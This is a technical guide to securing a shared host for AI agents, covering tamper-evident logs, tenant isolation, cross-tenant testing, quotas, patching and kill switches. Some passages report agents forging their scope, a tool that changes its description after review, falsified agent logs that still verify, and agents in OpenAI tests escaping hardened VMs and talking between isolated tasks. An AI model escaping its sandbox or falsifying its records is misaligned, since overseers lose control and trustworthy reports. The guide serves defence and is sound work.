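If Acme wrote down the last hash, 675, it will notice that the altered log ends in 155. The toy function is easy to cheat, because an amount of 1,480 in entry 2 would also give 640. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

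An administrator who can rewrite an entire hash-chained log can also recompute every hash, so the altered chain will still be valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a separate authorization server, therefore notes that a complete rewrite can be detected only with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that tenants must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept in the operator's own domain.

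### Proving that one entry is in the log

Checking the oldest entry in a chain of a million takes a hash for each later entry, or about 32 MB. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller. The logging service hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs under a root, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and Acme recomputes the path to the top:

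```text
2^19 =   524,288 entries, too few
2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, enough for one million
20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes
```

The operator should sign each root and send it to Acme, perhaps every hour. Without the signature, Acme could invent a root and accuse the operator of altering the log. If the operator later shows an outside auditor a different history, Acme can produce the signed root that contradicts it.

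Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a hash chain with Merkle trees and publish the roots on a public blockchain. Their recorder added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a million entries would take about 512 MB. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests. Publishing the roots cost 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events. By their comparison, a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. Acme and Birch both have contracts with the operator, so they can name a timestamping service or a public append-only log in those contracts, or keep the signed roots themselves.

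### What a valid chain cannot show

Hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false when written. Dai and colleagues made the coding agent aider omit a model reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The agent's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim to guarantee that the record is complete, and if an attacker takes over the host, they promise to protect only the entries written before the takeover.

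*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, says an auditor can verify that its log is complete without trusting the operator. This can be true of the entries the log has committed to, but not of actions that bypassed the system.

To find missing entries, Acme has to compare the operator's log with records the operator does not write. The design of the refund already produces two of these. Acme's authorization server records every refund token it issues, and the payment provider records every payment. Comparing the three gives results like these:

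| Operator's log | Acme's token record | Payment provider | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Token | Payment | Normal |
| Nothing | Token | Payment | The log lost or omitted an entry |
| Refund | Nothing | Payment | Somebody used a credential that Acme did not issue for this refund |
| Refund | Token | Nothing | The payment failed, or the tool reported it falsely |

Zhao applies this method to a claim much like Acme's, that a person approved every external email an agent sent. Before anyone reads a log, the parties agree on the exact policy, the period, the records that will settle the claim and who writes those records. In his constructed example, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email in the chat, but the authorization server's complete log contains no grant for it. That one email is enough to contradict the claim, while supporting the claim requires a matching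 grant for every delivery in the mail gateway's log.

A storage migration lost the authorization server's log for the hour in which another email in the example was sent. Zhao argues that an auditor should call this case undecidable. Reporting a violation would be wrong, because the grant may have existed. The operator should still be held responsible for losing the log, and a contract could say which side bears the loss when a record is missing. Otherwise, an operator might benefit from losing records that would count against it.

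Comparing the host's log with outside records works less well for actions that leave no outside trace. If the host lets Birch's agent read Acme's orders, no payment provider has a record of it. Acme then depends on the database's own access log, which the operator also controls. Acme could instead run its own server or use a confidential virtual machine that attests to the logging software.

### Giving tenants access without exposing each other

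A complete log contains customers' names, bank accounts and business volumes, and Acme must not see Birch's data. The simplest arrangement is a separate log for each tenant, with its own chain, tree and encryption key. In a shared tree, a proof can leak information because the hash next to Acme's entry may belong to Birch, and Acme could hash likely refunds until one matched. If the operator shares a tree, each entry needs a long random value that makes such guesses useless.

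Logging is harder when a call reads another tenant's data. If a bug returns Acme's orders to a call from Birch, the record of that call goes into Birch's log, which Acme is not allowed to read. The host should therefore check who owns the rows it returns and write an entry in every affected tenant's log. Acme's entry can give the time, the tables and the number of rows without naming Birch. With such entries, Asana's customers could have checked for themselves whether the 2025 exposure affected them, instead of requesting logs.

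Acme may also want to show an auditor a few entries without handing over the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event, so an auditor who examines three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot compute the others. Each event key is derived from a batch key, and anyone who obtains that key, for example through a subpoena, can read the entire batch. Acme and Birch therefore need separate master keys. Acme's log should also record each time the operator's support staff open Acme's entries.

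Even a log that nobody may alter needs a way to delete content, since a customer can ask Acme to erase their data. *aiAuthZ* stores the sensitive content encrypted outside the chain, which covers only the decisions and digests of that content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The hashes still verify afterwards, and the log still shows that the host allowed a refund at 10:40.

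A digest can reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess, as a bank account number may be. The sample record therefore stores the account number as a keyed hash (HMAC). Acme can confirm the account during a dispute as long as the key exists. If each customer's data has its own key, destroying that key prevents anyone from testing guesses against the hash.

The operator should base the retention period on how long a dispute can take to surface. It can delete prompts and attachments after a few weeks, but it should keep the decision, the approval signature and the payment reference for as long as somebody can contest the refund. Backups need the same schedule, or deleted content will survive in them.

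### Trace identifiers

One customer email can lead to a mail search, a script, an order lookup and a refund, each with its own record. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol documents how a request can carry trace context, a web standard for linking such steps, in three metadata fields: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The `traceparent` field contains an identifier that every step in a task shares.

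The client supplies these values, so they don't prove who sent the request. Birch could copy a trace identifier from one of Acme's messages, and a search on that identifier alone would show Birch's calls as part of the history of Acme's refund. The host should create its own identifier for each call, store the client's identifier as an unverified claim, and search only within one tenant's records.

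Trace data also makes a poor audit log. Nwodo and Garg describe it as a way to correlate records, since tracing systems typically keep only a sample of the data, and only briefly. MCP's logging feature is now deprecated in favour of ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, but neither makes a record tamper-evident by itself.

Trace identifiers can also reveal too much. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that passing them to another organisation discloses the rough size and shape of a workflow and who took part earlier. Before sending a request to the parcel carrier, the host should replace the identifiers with new ones and remove the `baggage` field, which can hold any text the client chose.

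### Standards and legal duties

Standards bodies are still drafting formats for agent records. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has the most support, since an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. It requires tamper-evident logs but does not specify a format. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, last updated on 7 September, is an individual proposal. It describes records of conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it cannot help when a service refuses to record an event or when all the operators collude. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the request.

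Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept their own append-only logs, and the other thirteen had no such log. Operators will have to build this part of the host themselves.

The law has general record-keeping duties in force, but its most specific one for AI systems comes later:

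| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 30: records of processing, and audits by the customer | The operator, when it handles personal data for Acme | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act: technical documentation for general-purpose models | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 12: event logs for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Providers of those systems | 2 December 2027 |
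| AI Act, Article 12: event logs for high-risk products, such as medical devices | Providers of those systems | 2 August 2028 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the most useful to Acme today. Article 28 requires a firm that processes personal data for a customer to give that customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits. It does not require a record of each tool call, so Acme's contract should specify the fields, the signed roots and the retention period.

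Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. An amending regulation postponed this duty. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

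An agent that handles refunds is probably not high-risk. But if another tenant uses the same host to screen job applicants, the logging duty will apply to that tenant's system, and the system's provider will need logs that the host can supply. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. Standards may fill some of that gap. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in August, and a European one was still awaiting approval in late September. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another postponement, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

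## Testing and operating the host

Before the operator admits Birch, an assessor has to test whether the host's controls work together in the service as it runs in production. The assessor can be an employee of the operator or an outside firm that Acme pays. They need a copy of the service with the production configuration, two test tenants standing in for Acme and Birch, and a test account at the payment provider. Each tenant should hold one order with a marker that appears nowhere else, such as an invented customer name. The assessor can then search for Acme's marker in everything the Birch test tenant obtains.

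### Following the refund through the host

The first test is an ordinary refund that should succeed. The employee asks, the manager approves, and the test account pays 480 euros once. Without this test, a server that refused everybody would pass every later test. Baig and colleagues guarded against the same problem in their database tests by confirming that a second, unrelated user's permissions returned that user's own rows.

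The assessor then repeats the refund and attacks one step at a time:

| Step | What the assessor tries | Expected refusal | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the host | Connect to the database and administration ports from the internet | No connection | Port scan and firewall log |
| Logging in | Send missing, expired, altered and misdirected tokens | Status code 401 | Replies and gateway log |
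| Calling the tool | Add a `tenant` argument to `issue_refund` | Invalid arguments | Tool schema and reply |
| Running the invoice script | Open another job's files, Docker's control socket and the metadata address | Every attempt fails | Logs of the proxy, firewall and probe server |
| Looking up the order | Ask for Birch's order number | The same "not found" as for an invented number | Reply and database log |
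| Using the credential | Use the token for order A-1041 on order A-1042 | The refund service refuses | The refund service's log |
| Using the approval | Change 480 euros to 4,800 after the manager approves | Digest mismatch | Approval record and signature |
| Paying | Crash the host after it marks the approval as used, then retry | The approval no longer works | The payment provider's record |
| Recording | Edit the amount in the stored log entry | The entry no longer matches the root that Acme holds | Both roots |

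Operators can test the login step with the bad requests that Baig and colleagues sent to their live server. They sent no token, an identity stated only in a forwarded header, a malformed or expired token, and an unsigned token that declared its algorithm as "none". They also damaged a signature, widened a token's scope without signing it again, and inserted a grant for the whole portfolio. The server answered 401 each time. A host that accepts several authorization servers also needs to be tested with a valid token meant for another service, which the Model Context Protocol forbids servers to accept, and with a valid token from Birch's authorization server that contains the email address of Acme's manager.

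A test can also be faulty. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of their scope tests could never fail, because it printed a fixed verdict whatever the database returned. They now compute the verdict from the returned rows. An assessor can catch this kind of error by switching off one check at a time in the test copy and confirming that the matching test fails.

### When Birch presents something that belongs to Acme

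In the next group of tests, Birch has a valid account and has obtained something of Acme's. Many of these tests can pass for the wrong reason, so each needs a second check:

| What Birch sends | Expected result | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's batch handle with Birch's own token | "Not found" | Acme can still use the handle, so it had not simply expired |
| Acme's access token | Refusal, if the token is tied to Acme's client | Acme's client can still use the token |
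| Acme's approval identifier with a matching refund | Refusal | Acme can still use the approval afterwards |
| Acme's sealed request state | Refusal | The same state works for the employee who received it |
| A request for the tool list, just after Acme's | Birch's own list | A repeat by Acme comes from the cache, so the cache was working |

A plain bearer token will fail the second test unless Birch sends it from its own cell and the host compares identities. The assessor should record the failure as a known exposure, along with the token's lifetime.

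The third test checks for sabotage as well as theft. If a refused attempt marks the approval as used, Birch can't spend Acme's money but can block Acme's refunds.

A developer can leak one tenant's cached results to another by copying example code. Model Context Protocol's guide to its PHP library shows code that caches the tool list as "public" for an hour. The guide limits "public" to results that are the same for every caller, but tool lists on a shared host may differ between tenants. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids caching the result of a call that the client retried with an answer or request state, because the cache key includes neither. The assessor should therefore complete a refund as Acme, send the same call as Birch and check whether the reply contains Acme's payment reference.

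An empty or damaged scope must return nothing. Baig and colleagues ran these cases against their largest indexed table:

| Scope | Rows returned |
|---|---|
| `[]` | 0 |
| Text that is not valid JSON | 0 |
| `[1, "abc", null]` | 0 |

For a user without tenants, the query builder adds the condition `1 = 0`, which no row satisfies. Leaving the condition out would return every tenant's rows. Because the test user had no rows under tenant 1, the third result shows that the database ignored the invalid input, but not that it still applied the valid entry. This is another reason to give each test tenant a known record.

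### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose the assessor sends 3,000 varied attacks and none succeeds. If each attack had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible:

```text
(1 - p)^n = 0.05   gives   p ≈ 3 / n
n = 3,000          gives   p ≈ 0.1%
100,000 calls a day × 0.1% = 100 failures a day
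```

The true failure rate may be zero, but the test cannot exclude 100 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the assessor would need 300,000 trials without a failure. Baig and colleagues saw no leaks in 33 trials of an agent with a standing instruction. For that result, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 9% on the leak rate, close to the 10% they calculated by another method.

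Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a drug trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples of more than 30 and says reviewers should first ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Thoroughness matters here too. If the assessor's search detects only half of all leaks, 3,000 trials with no detected leak bound the rate at 0.2%, or 200 failures a day.

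The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the calls the host will receive. This is reasonable for a model's everyday mistakes, but an attacker looks for the one input that works and then repeats it. Sending the same stolen handle 3,000 times reveals little more than sending it once, because ordinary code will treat it the same way each time. The assessor learns more from 3,000 different requests, including malformed and simultaneous ones.

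### What inspection can settle, and where it fails

Some controls can be checked without measuring a rate. The assessor can read the schema to confirm that `list_orders` has no tenant argument, and send one call with an extra argument to confirm that the server rejects it. A program can search the source code for any tool that opens its own database connection.

An inspection covers only what the assessor looks at. In the hotel trials, the schema was correct, but some agents got round it by forging their scope. A code analysis covers only the version analysed, so the operator should repeat it for every release.

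Written descriptions of a system also go out of date. Baig and colleagues kept a list of which database tables mark deleted records instead of removing them. Three entries were wrong, and one caused the server to return deleted records. Their tests now compare the list with the live database on every run. The same problem affects network settings. The AI laboratories found that test environments they believed to be offline had internet access.

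For OpenClaw cells, the command `openclaw fleet doctor` does part of this inspection. It checks each cell's hardening, resource limits, network mode and directory permissions. It also checks that the cell listens only on the machine's internal address. It returns an error code if any check fails, so the operator can run it every hour. It doesn't send requests from one tenant to another, so it cannot replace the cross-tenant tests.

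The assessor can also give an agent a shell in Birch's test cell and tell it to find Acme's marker. OpenAI ran a much larger version of this test, using its strongest models to attack its own training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Birch would need a path of the last kind to reach Acme. A small operator can't match that effort, but it can turn each path its agent finds into a permanent test. The operator should run the drill with no real outside connections.

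### Quotas for each tenant

Birch can harm Acme without reading its data, by using up the resources they share. Suppose the host has room for 206 script microVMs, twice the expected peak for 500 tenants. If Birch starts 206 long scripts at once, every other tenant has to wait. A cap of ten per tenant limits Birch to less than 5% of the pool, but 21 tenants at their caps would still fill it. The host also needs a queue that starts one job per tenant in turn, so that Acme's single invoice doesn't wait behind Birch's hundred.

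Fleet sets no limit on disk space by default. Its `--disk` option caps only the container's own file layer, and OpenClaw advises using the host's file-system quotas for the directories that hold a tenant's data. Without quotas, Birch's agent could fill the disk until Acme's cell can no longer save anything.

The host should also limit tool calls, model spending, outbound requests and open approvals. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a gateway can use MCP's tool-name headers to limit the rate of calls. The gateway should count each call against the tenant in the verified token.

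### Tool updates that change behaviour after review

A tool can change after it passes review, as happened when the malicious WhatsApp server replaced its harmless description. The host should store a hash of each approved tool's name, description and schema, and compare that hash with a new one whenever it fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, the host should disable the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

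This check doesn't cover the tool's code. The operator should pin the container image of any tool it runs itself by digest, a hash of the image's contents. By default, Fleet records the image under the tag `latest`, and an upgrade fetches whatever image has that tag at the time, so two cells upgraded a week apart may run different software under the same name. A tool on somebody else's server can change without visible signs, so the host has to limit the damage by restricting the tool's credential and network access.

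To withdraw a dangerous tool, the host has to refuse calls to it as well as remove it from the list. Under the Model Context Protocol's caching rules, a list's lifetime is an estimate, and servers may change the list before that lifetime ends. A client with an hour-old copy may therefore keep calling the tool after it has been removed.

### Patching

Cybernews counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities in 2026, about 20 a day, and the operator can't reboot for each one. The operator should first fix flaws that a tenant's script or a stranger's request can reach, which are those in the kernel, the container runtime, the virtual machine monitor and the public proxy. A flaw in a program that runs only inside a single-use microVM can usually wait.

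Some flaws leave no time to react to an attack. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one in versions before 2026.1.29, where an attacker could steal a gateway's token and take over the gateway within milliseconds of a victim visiting a crafted link. The university advised users who had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version to update and to replace their tokens and credentials.

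Upgrading 500 cells one after another takes more than eight hours if each needs a minute, or 50 minutes if the cells are spread over ten machines that work in parallel. Fleet's health check after an upgrade shows only that the gateway is running. A release that broke the approval check would still pass, so the operator should upgrade a test cell first and repeat the cross-tenant tests there. Fleet doesn't patch the host's kernel, and rebooting to apply a patch interrupts every tenant on the machine.

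### Stopping everything a tenant is running

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central service that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, the fastest halt time among the cases described here. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once somebody stops the job, the service refuses its requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from cached permissions, which OpenAI keeps because of the number of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

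The 35 seconds quoted for OpenAI's kill switch doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's September run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer saw the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that the failure to stop automatically led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The switch helps only if the person on duty has the authority to use it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI had published no independent test results, and the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model.

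That last limit matters more on a tool host, where a script with a credential can do harm without further help from a model. To stop Acme's jobs, the operator has to close several paths in order:

1. The gateway refuses new calls from Acme's agents and users.
2. The credential broker stops attaching Acme's credentials, and the host requests no more refund tokens.
3. The host kills Acme's sandboxes from outside and empties its job queue.
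4. The host cancels open approvals and standing permissions.
5. Acme revokes the refund tokens already issued, which otherwise work for up to five minutes.
6. The operator and Acme compare the payment provider's record with the log to find what went through.

The command `openclaw fleet stop acme` stops the cell, and Fleet's restart policy leaves it stopped. The command does not stop microVMs that the operator started outside the cell. The operator should rehearse the whole sequence with a test tenant and measure the time from the decision to stop until the last payment that the provider accepts. At one refund a second, a 35-second delay would let 35 more refunds through.

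### Rotating secrets after a suspected theft

The operator should practise replacing every secret before it has to, including gateway tokens, tenants' API keys, the key that seals request state and the key that signs the log. In a planned change, the host can accept the old request-state key for ten minutes, because the state sealed with it lasts that long. If the key is stolen, the host should refuse it at once and let calls that depend on it fail. In both cases, the operator should then try the old secret to confirm that it no longer works.

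When Fleet upgrades a cell, it copies the existing gateway token into the new container, so a stolen token stays valid if the operator only patches the compromised cell. Restoring a backup, however, replaces the token.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends first stopping the gateway, closing its network exposure and freezing access, then replacing credentials, and then examining the logs, transcripts and recent configuration changes. By default, the log file is in `/tmp/openclaw`, which is outside the directories Fleet preserves during an upgrade. The operator should therefore copy the logs before replacing the container, or the upgrade may destroy them.

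### Telling the other tenants

If the attacker got in through Birch's cell, the operator has to find out whether they reached Acme's. The operator should tell Acme early, even before it knows the answer. Asana notified its customers twelve days after the bug was discovered. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a firm that processes personal data for a customer must notify the customer of a breach without undue delay, and Acme then has its own duties to regulators and to the people affected.

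A useful notice gives the period, the kinds of data and number of records that left Acme's boundary, and the credentials Acme should replace. The cross-tenant entries in Acme's log can supply most of this.

### When a tenant leaves

If Birch cancels its contract, `openclaw fleet rm birch` removes its stopped cell but keeps the data. Deleting the data also requires `--purge-data --force`. Before deleting anything, Fleet checks that each target is exactly Birch's directory and not a link to somewhere else, so a damaged registry entry can't make it delete Acme's files.

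Birch's data will also be in places that Fleet does not manage:

- backups, snapshots, search indexes and caches
- tokens and keys at outside services, which Birch or the operator has to revoke there
- the entry that ties Birch's authorization server to a tenant, and its managers' passkeys
- logs that the contract or the law requires the operator to keep for a time

The operator can easily test the deletion by searching these places for Birch's marker order. The operator should also never reuse the name `birch`, because a later customer with that name might inherit a leftover directory, handle or permission.

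### Minimum requirements for tenants who may be hostile

The operator should admit competitors such as Acme and Birch only if all of the following hold:

1. The host authenticates every request, checks the token's audience and ties each issuer to one tenant.
2. Each tenant has its own cell, storage, credentials and encryption keys, and no role over the host.
3. Every script runs in a single-use microVM, or under gVisor if the operator has no physical servers.
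4. Sandboxes have no network access except to listed destinations, and a test from inside confirms this.
5. A broker outside the sandbox holds the credentials, and each credential covers one tenant and one task.
6. A named person at the tenant approves large payments on a separate device, for the exact action and once.
7. Each tenant has its own log and regularly receives its signed root.
8. Quotas cover processors, memory, disk, sandboxes, model spending and approvals.
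9. Changed tools stay disabled until somebody reviews them.
10. The operator has passed the cross-tenant tests on the current release and has rehearsed stopping and deleting a tenant.
11. Any tenant that distrusts the operator runs on a machine that somebody else administers.

### Minimum requirements for a team that trusts its members

A team can share one gateway. OpenClaw's *Trust model* describes named roles as guardrails for collaboration, which is enough for colleagues who only need protection from each other's mistakes. Strangers can still write to the team's agent, so some controls remain necessary:

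1. Each person has their own login, and the gateway listens only on a private address. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that its container images listen more widely by default.
2. Scripts that open outside files run in a sandbox with restricted network access.
3. The agent's credentials cover only its tasks and have spending limits.
4. Payments and deletions need a person's approval of the exact action.
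5. Somebody installs security updates promptly and regularly runs `openclaw security audit`, which reports settings that have drifted from the safe defaults.
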